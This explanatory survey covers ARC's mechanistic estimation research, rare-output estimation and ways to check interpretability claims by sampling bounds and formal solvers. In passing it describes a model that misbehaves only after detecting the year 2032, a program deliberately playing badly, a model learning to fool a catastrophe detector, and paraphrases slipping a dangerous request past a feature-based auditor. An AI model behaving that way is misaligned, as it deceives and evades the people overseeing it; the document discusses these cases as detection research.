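ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but a mechanistic estimator must not rely on the assumption behind sampling, that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a quick analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampling estimator would return 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the remaining inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists,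 and the mechanistic estimator may return 1 only when it has that explanation.

A mechanistic estimator may choose at random what to examine, as long as it doesn't treat what it examined as representative. A researcher at ARC, writing in June 2026, gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Sampling and a mechanistic estimator can both add up the scores of the same m randomly chosen numbers. Sampling then divides the total by m. A mechanistic estimator that treats the scores as unrelated coin flips divides it by 2³⁰, because it estimates the score of every unexamined number as zero.

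Because this condition is informal, nobody can strictly prove or refute the general principle. Researchers can still test particular algorithms against sampling, and ARC considers its researchers' sense of what counts as mechanistic clear enough to guide their work.

### Why deduction might keep up with sampling

A circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs might output 1 on 49% of the possible input combinations, while mean propagation, a simple method that treats the inputs to every gate as independent, predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the discrepancy. ARC argues that a gap too large to be due to chance must have a structural cause, which an explanation can describe.

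Mean propagation can give a wrong estimate when different gates share inputs. In the circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3), each bracket is true 1/4 of the time, so mean propagation estimates that the whole circuit is true 1/16 of the time. But the circuit is true whenever all three inputs are true, which is 1/8 of the time. An explanation that mentions the shared x2 lets us correct the estimate without running the circuit.

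Alternatively, only ten of the 100 inputs might affect the output, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, for no further reason. The explanation then only needs to identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can count those and assume that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1. ARC expects this estimate to be only somewhat more accurate than sampling, which is why the general principle requires only that an estimator match sampling. ARC hopes to do much better on trained networks because they have much more structure.

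### Stopping the explanation from containing the answer

The simple version of the principle is flawed because the explanation π can be the network's average output itself, which G can then copy. This meets the time and accuracy conditions without explaining why the average is what it is.

ARC repairs the principle by splitting each input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation must be fixed before the context is drawn at random, and G must then estimate the average over x for that context:

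E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Take x1 as the context in the running example and x2 as the remainder. When x1 is 0.6, the neuron's mean output is 0.59, and when x1 is 0, it is about 0.12. An explanation that contains only the overall mean, 0.511, gets both wrong. With a 100-bit context, there are about 10³⁰ averages to know, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the weights. (If the context is only a few bits long, the explanation could still list them all.)

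The estimator has to be accurate only on average over contexts, because a network could treat the context as a program and run it, and no explanation written in advance could cover every possible program.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation using the same random choices as the training algorithm. This must take at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC thinks doubling the total computation would be well worthwhile if it avoided a catastrophe.

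The June 2026 post from ARC gives a further reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who watched training might still have recorded the structure as it formed.

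### Measuring an explanation in bits

Matching sampling is a practical target. For deciding whether an explanation is complete, ARC uses a different measure, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries ten. Then

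total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise remaining given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts everything in it that could have been different. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs seems equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that this gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256·log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

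The circuit also has an OR gate in one half wherever the other half has an AND gate, and its NOT gates follow a regular pattern across the halves. This makes one half the exact negation of the other, so the final gate computes "A or not A", which is always true.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
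| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but it makes the final step possible. A table listing all 256 outputs would also leave no surprise, but the table would take 256 bits. ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation only when no other explanation has a lower total, as may happen when a network has memorised unrelated facts.

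The last explanation of the circuit is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require explanations to be proofs. A proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, which makes proved lower bounds on accuracy loose or hard to compute for large networks. ARC's alternative, which it calls a heuristic explanation, rests on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what it describes. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we can estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. If someone later points out a pattern, the estimate has to change. A mechanistic estimate is therefore a best guess, without a guaranteed maximum error for any particular network.

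ARC claims "full understanding" of a trained network when the total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates, for instance, takes ten bits of optimisation.

### A network with ten parameters

The clearest example of full understanding is the smallest AlgZoo network that ARC discusses, a recurrent network with two hidden neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x0 and then x1, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and has to report the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

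ARC also wrote down weights that do the task perfectly. Call the two hidden neurons a and b. After the network reads x0, they are

a = ReLU(x0) and b = ReLU(−x0),

so a − b equals x0, and the pair has stored the number along with its sign. After it reads x1, they become

a = ReLU(x1 − x0) and b = ReLU(x0 − x1).

The network's score for position 0 is a − b, which is x1 − x0, and its score for position 1 is b − a, which is x0 − x1. The smaller number therefore always gets the higher score.

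The trained network works in a similar way, but its weights are less tidy. Let Δ be its score for position 1 minus its score for position 0. Δ should be negative when x0 is smaller and positive when x1 is smaller. Because the network has no biases, its linear regions are wedges that meet at the origin, and there are six of them. In each wedge,

Δ = a0·x0 − a1·x1,

where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that depend on the wedge.

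In four of the wedges, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. For example, if 0 < x0 < x1 and a1 > a0, then a1·x1 > a0·x0, so Δ is negative, as it should be. ARC checked the coefficients and found that the network makes no mistakes in these four wedges.

The other two wedges contain the line x0 = x1, where the right answer changes. If a0 and a1 were equal there, Δ would change sign exactly on that line. In fact they differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the line where Δ changes sign by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. The network is wrong only in the two slivers between the lines. Its inputs are equally likely to point in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle:

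(2/4,096) / (2π) ≈ 1/13,000.

This estimate is very close to the measured error rate. ARC computed it with a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise comes to 40 bits:

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size, account for 14 bits.
- Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges accounts for 4 bits.
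- The near-equality of the coefficients in two wedges accounts for 22 bits, or 11 for each, since 2,048 is 2¹¹.

Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to push the coefficients together in the two wedges along the line. This figure is ARC's judgement and has not been measured. The storage size of the weights gives only an upper limit, 320 bits for ten 32-bit numbers. The estimate of the error rate is better supported than the claim of full understanding, because it can be checked directly.

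### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every linear region separately would add too much surprise, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions with one check. The resulting estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one. ARC also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

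The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, finds the second-largest of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked at what individual neurons do. After rescaling, two of them, which ARC numbers 2 and 4, approximately follow the rules

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(input − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Suppose the network reads 3 and then 5. After the first number, neuron 2 is 0 and neuron 4 is 3. After the second, neuron 2 is 3 and neuron 4 is 2. Their values always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 gives the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 gives how much the latest number raised the maximum.

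Three more neurons, numbered 1, 6 and 7, build on these two. Neuron 6, for instance, is approximately the largest number so far, excluding the second-latest, minus the latest number. This gave ARC the idea for a network that computes the largest number with each position left out in turn. The hand-built version uses 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time.

ARC predicted five neurons closely, but this was not enough to estimate the trained network's accuracy well or to explain why it is 95.3% rather than, say, 90%. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC did not match them to neurons in the hand-built network. It also did not analyse the small errors in its formulas, which matter more for the more complicated neurons.

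ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with a squared error no larger than sampling would give for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, particularly since the accuracy is already known. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

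In August 2026, a commenter on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) responded to the challenge. The commenter reported computing the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, which matches the sampled figure to six decimal places. The evidence is an AI-written summary of a private code repository. The summary doesn't include results for noisy versions of the network or compare the method's compute use with that of sampling, so it doesn't show that the method meets the challenge. The exact match is also odd, because even a billion runs would leave an uncertainty of about 0.000007 in the sampled figure.

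ARC wrote earlier in the same thread that "explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone for us" and that it could not yet do so even for the simplest networks. This seems to conflict with ARC's account of the ten-parameter network. The likely explanation is that ARC now wants a method that scales as well as training does, and nobody could extend the wedge-by-wedge analysis to a large network.

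### Estimates for wide random networks

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of a randomly initialised network without running it. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

The algorithm uses cumulant propagation. Cumulants are summary statistics of a probability distribution, including means, variances, covariances, and higher-order cumulants that describe how three or more variables vary together. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, uses them to estimate the cumulants of the first layer's activations, and continues layer by layer to the output.

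The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron with weights 3 and 4 and no bias follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its mean activation after the ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. A second-layer neuron's mean pre-activation is the weighted sum of the first-layer neurons' mean activations. The variance of that pre-activation depends on how the first-layer neurons vary together, so the algorithm also needs their covariances. The second-layer pre-activations no longer follow an exact bell curve, because the ReLU has cut off part of each first-layer distribution. Higher-order cumulants correct for this, and the algorithm tracks more of them when more computation is available.

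For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling to within an error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to at most n/ε² if ε is small enough relative to the width. It should therefore beat sampling in any sufficiently wide network, though we can't tell from the theory how wide. ARC tested its algorithms on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, measuring compute in arithmetic operations. The best ones beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth as many operations.

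The advantage was larger still for rare outputs. N random runs give almost no information about events much rarer than one in N. With about the same number of operations, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. For example, the computation needed for a million runs would sometimes be enough to estimate the chance of a one-in-a-hundred-million event.

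These comparisons are based on the number of operations, not running time. ARC did little to optimise its code for real hardware, and sampling often finished sooner. ARC also used the estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked, but no better than the ordinary method.

The algorithm extends earlier successes on simpler random problems. *Competing with sampling* describes one such problem, estimating how often a random vector falls on the positive side of all of several random planes. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. ARC handled the planes one at a time, updating a polynomial that approximates the combined condition. A later ARC post generalizes this problem to estimating the average of a product of random functions.

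### Deep networks and a contest

Cumulant propagation gets worse as networks get deeper. To encourage improvements, ARC launched a contest in 2026 with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants submit a program that takes a random network's weights and estimates each neuron's average activation within a fixed number of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

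In the first main phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. For the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

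Sampling itself can also be improved. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a contestant's report on a first-phase entry, describes running every network on the same fixed, evenly spread set of inputs instead of random ones, with a faster way of multiplying matrices. The entry scored about 4.2 times better than plain random sampling, though a method like this does not explain why a network has the average it does. So far, efficiency alone is therefore a strong argument for mechanistic estimates in wide, shallow random networks but a weak one in deep networks.

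### Rare outputs of language models

Estimating the probability of rare events in trained language models is directly useful for safety. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well only until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing may never trigger the bad behavior. A failure that is very rare in testing can also become common when the inputs change, as this one would in 2032.

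Hilton's team tested several methods on transformers with one to four layers and found that white-box methods, which use the model's internals, beat naive sampling. This is evidence that weights contain usable information about rare outputs, but white-box methods aren't necessarily mechanistic. For example, a white-box method can still rely on sampling by using the weights to choose promising inputs and then running the model on them. The models were also far smaller than those in everyday use.

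### From random to trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, because every network is random before training, and the inductive step updates the estimate as each round of training changes the weights. Activations in wide random networks nearly follow bell curves, so cumulant propagation needs only a few low-order corrections to work on them. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track, so an explanation would have to specify which ones matter.

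ARC's main attempt at this so far concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution, and called the setting "fairly narrow". In ARC's June 2026 post, a researcher giving a personal view wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which explaining a network's structure improves an estimate, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

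The theory assumes a known input distribution, such as a bell curve, but only data can show how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from recorded inputs and then calculate the model's average output. The argument for treating the inputs and the model differently is that training might have shaped the model to fool its testers, whereas nothing has shaped real inputs that way.

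### What an average leaves out

An average implies very little about the output on any given input. The constant prediction 0.511 meets the average criterion for the neuron in the running example, but it is too high by 0.511 at (0, 0) and too low by 0.969 at (1, 1).

Averages for particular contexts are more informative. The narrower the context, the closer the average comes to a prediction about a single input, and if the context is the whole input, the average is the output itself. But the principle's accuracy condition applies to contexts drawn at random, so an estimator could meet it and still be badly wrong about a few unusual ones.

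In a reply to a comment on *Returning to ARC*, ARC described what such averages might show about a chess program. A good explanation should give the program's chance of winning from a particular position with less computation than playing many games. The explanation would contain only quantities like the probability of victory, never the claim that the program "is not trying to win". But the estimated probability should be lower in any positions where the program plays badly on purpose.

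### ARC's two bets and their critics

Christiano describes ARC's plan as resting on two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, meaning that a deductive estimate can approximately reproduce what experiments find. If simulated billiard balls favour one side of a table, or a search algorithm succeeds 99% of the time when one expected 1%, somebody eventually works out why in essentially every case. Neural networks are an exception so far. Researchers can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they cannot deduce the rate from its weights. Christiano thinks this bet is very likely to succeed, because he sees networks as more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

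The riskier bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Training finds behaviours by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce error, and ARC hopes to find explanations in a similar way and with similar effort. Christiano gives this less than even odds. He takes some encouragement from mathematics, where people have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them the same way. The bet may be less promising than this record suggests, because phenomena that people can find unaided are probably easier to explain than those found by a search over billions of weights.

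Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

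One commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but that P = NP had little to do with it. The comparison would be closer if ARC hoped to explain arbitrary finished programs. The "train and explain" version only requires explanations of networks when the explaining algorithm has access to their training, and nobody has to be able to verify those explanations. Another commenter worried that compact explanations of how AI systems perform tasks could help developers build more capable systems.

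A more basic objection concerns which quantity to estimate. A commenter argued that whether a system serves people's intentions depends on what they meant, the situation and the later effects of its actions, none of which can be determined from the weights. An estimate of how often a catastrophe detector returns 1 is useful only if the detector recognises catastrophes, and a capable model might learn to fool it. ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag inputs on which the detector returns 0 for an unusual reason. ARC acknowledged in its June 2026 post that nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture. Replying to a similar question, Christiano said that ARC is working for now on precisely defined quantities, and that his ideas for handling the rest are "far from a complete story".

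## How can a prediction claim be checked without trying every input?

Most prediction claims cover far more inputs than anyone can run. One way to check such a claim is to test a random sample of inputs and estimate how often the prediction fails. Another is to prove from the weights that it never fails in some region of inputs. Sampling takes little compute and works for a component of any size, but it can miss rare failures. A proof can rule these out within the region it covers, but researchers have so far produced such proofs only for small networks or small regions.

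### How many samples does a check need?

Take a threshold claim, and let p be the true disagreement rate. Draw n inputs independently from the input distribution, run the component and the predictor on each, and let p̂ be the fraction on which they disagree. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that p̂ is far from p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·e^(−2nt²).

To be 95% sure of an error below t, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for n:

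n = ln(2/0.05) / (2t²) ≈ 3.689 / (2t²).

For t = 0.01, or one percentage point, n is about 18,400. Halving the error to half a point takes four times as many samples. Because n doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, 18,400 runs are enough whether an input is two numbers or a photograph.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for rates near 50%, where estimates vary most, so its error bound is wider than necessary when disagreements are rare. For example, the adder explanation predicts the wrong side of τ = 1 on 0.74% of the square. A sample of 18,400 inputs would contain about 136 of these errors, and the estimated rate would typically be off by only 0.06 percentage points.

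If a random sample of n inputs contains no disagreements, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate p is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of n agreements in a row is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which is below 5% once np exceeds 3. The bound is 1% for 300 inputs and 0.016% for 18,400. Ruling out a rate of one in a million requires about three million inputs with no disagreements. The bound never reaches zero, so a random sample can't establish exact prediction or a worst-case error.

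Average errors are harder to check than disagreement rates because a single error can be very large. If a predictor is off by 100 on one input in a hundred million and otherwise exact, a sample of 18,400 inputs would almost certainly contain no errors. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages if the error has a known cap. If no squared error exceeds B, estimating the mean squared error to within t takes B² times as many samples as the formula above gives.

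### Choosing the best of many explanations

The figure of 18,400 applies to an explanation chosen before the sample was drawn. Researchers often score thousands of candidate explanations on the same data and keep the best. If each of 10,000 estimates has a 5% chance of being off by more than a percentage point, about 500 of them may be, and the candidates whose scores are too high by chance are the most likely to be chosen.

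The usual correction is the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one bad estimate is at most the sum of the individual chances. Dividing the permitted 5% among 10,000 candidates gives

n = ln(2 × 10,000/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 64,500.

With this many samples, we can be 95% sure that all 10,000 estimates are within one percentage point of the truth, including the winner's. The required number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates would take only about 87,500 samples. We can also choose a winner on one dataset and then test it on 18,400 fresh inputs. This gives an unbiased score for the winner, but doesn't show whether the first dataset led us to reject a better candidate.

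### A guarantee for neuron labels

Yan and colleagues use this reasoning to give guarantees for methods that label a neuron with a concept from a list. They describe labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept. Theorems about how well a classifier's score holds up on new data therefore also apply to labels.

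Let s(c) be the true similarity between the neuron and a concept c over the input distribution, and ŝ(c) the similarity measured on a dataset. Let r(δ) be a margin that the error in one such score exceeds with probability at most δ. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|ŝ(c) − s(c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every concept c in the list C.

The list must be finite, and the dataset must consist of independent draws from the input distribution. The winning concept's true score is then at most 2r(δ/|C|) below that of the best concept on the list, since the winner's measured score may be too high by one margin and the best concept's too low by another. For accuracy, r is the Hoeffding margin, so 64,500 images are enough to choose, from 10,000 labels, one whose accuracy is within two percentage points of the best.

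Other scores use only part of the dataset. Precision depends only on images that contain the concept, and recall only on images that strongly activate the neuron. (Yan and colleagues swap these two names because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept.) They also study AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. The table uses their formulas to show how many images are needed to measure one concept's score to within a percentage point at 95% confidence. It covers two cases from their simulations, and in both the neuron activates strongly on 5% of images.

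| Score | Images that count | Concept in 5% of images | Concept in 0.1% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| Recall | Neuron is high | 369,000 | 369,000 |
| IoU | Neuron is high or concept is present | 263,000 | 368,000 |
| Precision | Concept is present | 369,000 | 18.4 million |
| AUROC | Pairs with and without the concept | 388,000 | 18.5 million |

The simulations mostly agreed with the formulas. Accuracy settled fastest for both the rare and the common concept. AUROC and precision were by far the slowest for the rare concept, but AUROC was second fastest for the common one, so its formula overestimates how long it takes to settle in that case.

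Accuracy is still a poor score for neurons that are rarely active. In the rare case, accuracy is 95.08% even though fewer than 2% of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept. Predicting that the neuron is never high would score 95%.

In a second simulation, the method chose among 1,000 candidate concepts. The gap between the chosen concept's true score and the best true score shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as expected from the theorem. With a real image classifier, the chosen labels also depended on the number of images. One neuron's labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" as the sample varied from 100 to 50,000 images.

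### Would another dataset give the same label?

When two concepts have nearly equal scores, a slightly different dataset can change which one scores highest. Yan and colleagues measure this with the bootstrap. They draw 100 new datasets from the original, each the same size, allowing images to repeat. They label the neuron on each dataset and count how often each concept is chosen. They then collect concepts, from most to least frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

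The chance that this set contains the right concept also has a lower bound, provided that the right concept is on the list and its true score beats every other by at least Δ. Each run then picks the wrong concept with probability at most p, where r(p/|C|) = Δ/2. The set would miss the right concept only if that concept won at most five of the 100 runs, which is very unlikely when p is small.

This argument assumes the 100 runs are independent, but they all reuse the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, the resamples will be too, so the guarantee is weaker than stated. The paper's main text and appendix also give different formulas for the bound, with p and 1 − p swapped.

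The bootstrap is still useful for finding unstable labels. Yan and colleagues applied it to two labelling methods: NetDissect, which compares activations with human annotations of images, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained to match images with text. The table shows the average share of runs that produced the most frequent label.

| Image classifier | CLIP-Dissect | NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
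| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

For ConvNeXt-Base, it took an average of seven NetDissect labels to cover 90% of the runs. A single label for such a neuron would probably change with another sample. In one test of CLIP-Dissect, the 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because the network's activations need computing only once.

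### Changed inputs and adversaries

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution the sample was drawn from. If users sent only inputs from the thin strip where the adder explanation predicts the wrong side of τ = 1, the disagreement rate would jump from 0.74% to 100%, and we could not have predicted the jump from any test on the old distribution.

An adversary needs only one bad input, not a change to the whole distribution. A prediction that holds on all 18,400 sampled inputs could still fail 0.016% of the time. On a ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels, where every picture is equally likely, it could fail on 2 × 10²⁶ pictures. Someone with access to the weights can search for a failing input directly.

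Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how rewording an input changes explanations of language models. They compared the 20 most active features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders before and after a paraphrase, dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one list. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym lowered this ratio to 0.37 on average across layers, and having another model rewrite the sentence lowered it to 0.13. In their illustration, a synonym changes the main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the features would let a dangerous request through.

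Some of this change may be faithful to the model, because the model itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. Separating faithful change from error requires proving a bound on how far the replacement differs from the model on the altered inputs.

### Turning a claim into a problem for a solver

A solver can prove a claim about every input by showing that no counterexample exists. Eleftheriadis and colleagues write both networks as a list of constraints and add the negation of the claim. The claim is true if no values satisfy all the constraints, and any values that do satisfy them include an input for which the claim is false.

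Suppose we want to prove that the adder explanation is never off by more than 0.02 on the unit square. The constraints are:

- **Domain:** 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.
- **Neuron:** z = x1 + 0.98·x2 − 0.5, and either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0.
- **Explanation:** z′ = x1 + x2 − 0.5, and either z′ ≥ 0 and h′ = z′, or z′ < 0 and h′ = 0.
- **Negated claim:** |h − h′| > 0.02.

The two either-or choices give four cases. If both functions are active, they differ by 0.02·x2, which is at most 0.02. If neither is active, they don't differ at all. If only the explanation is active, then h = 0 and h′ = z + 0.02·x2, which is below 0.02 because z is negative. The neuron can't be active alone, because z′ is never less than z. No case has a solution, so the claim holds for every point in the square.

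If we lower the allowed error to 0.015, the solver can return (0.9, 1), where the two outputs differ by 0.02. Other criteria change only the last constraint. For exact prediction, it becomes h ≠ h′. For the threshold τ = 1, it requires exactly one output to be above 1, and (0.51, 1) is a solution.

This method works only for explanations that can be written as constraints, and "responds to cats" can't be. One could use a second network to detect cats, but the proof would then be about whatever that network classifies as a cat. The solver must also support the operations the component uses. Most solvers of this kind can't handle exponentials, so they can't check attention heads unless one approximates the softmax function.

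### How large a network can a solver handle?

Eleftheriadis and colleagues first compared networks with identical copies of themselves. The solver confirmed the match for networks of up to 5.6 million parameters, taking about 24 minutes for the largest.

The solver did much worse when the networks differed. Pairs of classifiers were trained to detect three consecutive ones in a ten-bit string. The largest pair for which the solver proved any kind of equivalence was a network with one layer of 35 neurons and another with two layers of 15. It took 182 seconds to prove that these two always choose the same class. For larger pairs, the solver found a counterexample, ran out of memory or reached the ten-minute limit. If only actual bit strings matter, running both networks on all 1,024 of them would have been quicker.

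Even a change to one of the 7,960 weights in a classifier of handwritten digits was hard to check. The solver took 30 seconds to prove that the scores stayed within a loose tolerance, but couldn't determine in ten minutes whether the original and altered networks always chose the same digit. With two altered weights, it couldn't prove or disprove any of the claims.

Refuting a false claim is usually easier than proving a true one, because one counterexample is enough. For a pair of digit classifiers with 200 neurons per layer, a solver took about two minutes to find an input on which they disagreed. So running a solver on an explanation can be worthwhile even when a proof is unlikely.

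### Why some checks are hard for any method

A better solver would help, but it can't remove the difficulty entirely, because deciding whether two ReLU networks agree to within ε is coNP-complete. This means that a false claim always has a short disproof, and that the problem is as hard as any other with that property. The disproof is a list of which neurons are active at the counterexample. Given that list, the remaining constraints are linear, so a computer can quickly confirm that the networks differ by more than ε on some input.

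A construction in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows why the problem is hard. It starts with a logical formula made of q clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the question of whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known method answers this quickly for every formula. We can turn the formula into a ReLU network with one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable. The function clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) limits a number to the range from 0 to 1.

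1. For each variable, one node computes clip(2x − 1), which is 1 when the variable is true, and another computes clip(1 − 2x), which is 1 when it is false.
2. For each clause, a node adds the three matching values and clips the sum.
3. The output is ReLU(sum of clause nodes − (q − 1)), which is positive only if every clause node is.

If some choice satisfies the formula, the network outputs 1 on the corresponding input. If none does, every input leaves at least one clause node at 0, so the output is always 0. The explanation "this network always outputs 0" is therefore correct to within 0.5 exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking even this simple explanation can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary formula of this kind has a solution, and a method that was fast on every network would prove that P = NP. Trained networks may be easier to check than these artificial ones, but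 this isn't guaranteed.

Wurm designed the construction to study rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". For example, a rule might say "if both inputs are above 0.76, the neuron exceeds 1". Programs have extracted such rules from networks for three decades, often with methods that involve guesswork, but Wurm knew of no earlier work on verifying them. Checking one rule against a ReLU network is coNP-complete, whether the rule's conditions are bounds on single inputs, inequalities between weighted sums, or requirements that at least m of n conditions hold. Rules such as "raising x1 never lowers the output" are equally hard to check.

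Correct rules may still not describe the network fully. Wurm calls a set of rules exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for every input, and proves that a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of if-then rules fits only a constant function. Wherever a network's output varies with its input, one can shift the output slightly within a small region without breaking any rule, because each rule only confines the output to a set of values. A finite list of these rules can therefore predict a varying neuron only approximately, either to within an error or on the correct side of a threshold. The adder explanation avoids this limit because it is a formula that relates the output to the input.

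### Proofs for small regions

Specialised verifiers can handle larger networks by giving up exactness. They calculate a range that must contain each neuron's output instead of splitting every ReLU into two cases. Any claim they prove is true, but they may fail to prove some true claims because the ranges can be too wide.

A verifier can prove a tighter bound by tracking the difference between the neuron and its explanation than by bounding each output separately. On the unit square, the neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.48 and the adder explanation's between 0 and 1.5, so these ranges alone show only that the two differ by at most 1.5. But their pre-activations differ by 0.02·x2, which is at most 0.02, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so their outputs also differ by at most 0.02. This proves the claim without considering any cases.

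*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used such a verifier to find circuits in image classifiers. The search started with the whole network and set components to zero one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit's scores stayed close to the network's. One version checked this on sample images. Another required a proof that it held for every image in a small neighbourhood of the samples. The table shows how many circuits from the sampled search also passed the stricter test, and how much computation the proofs took.

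| Images | Sampled circuits that passed | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
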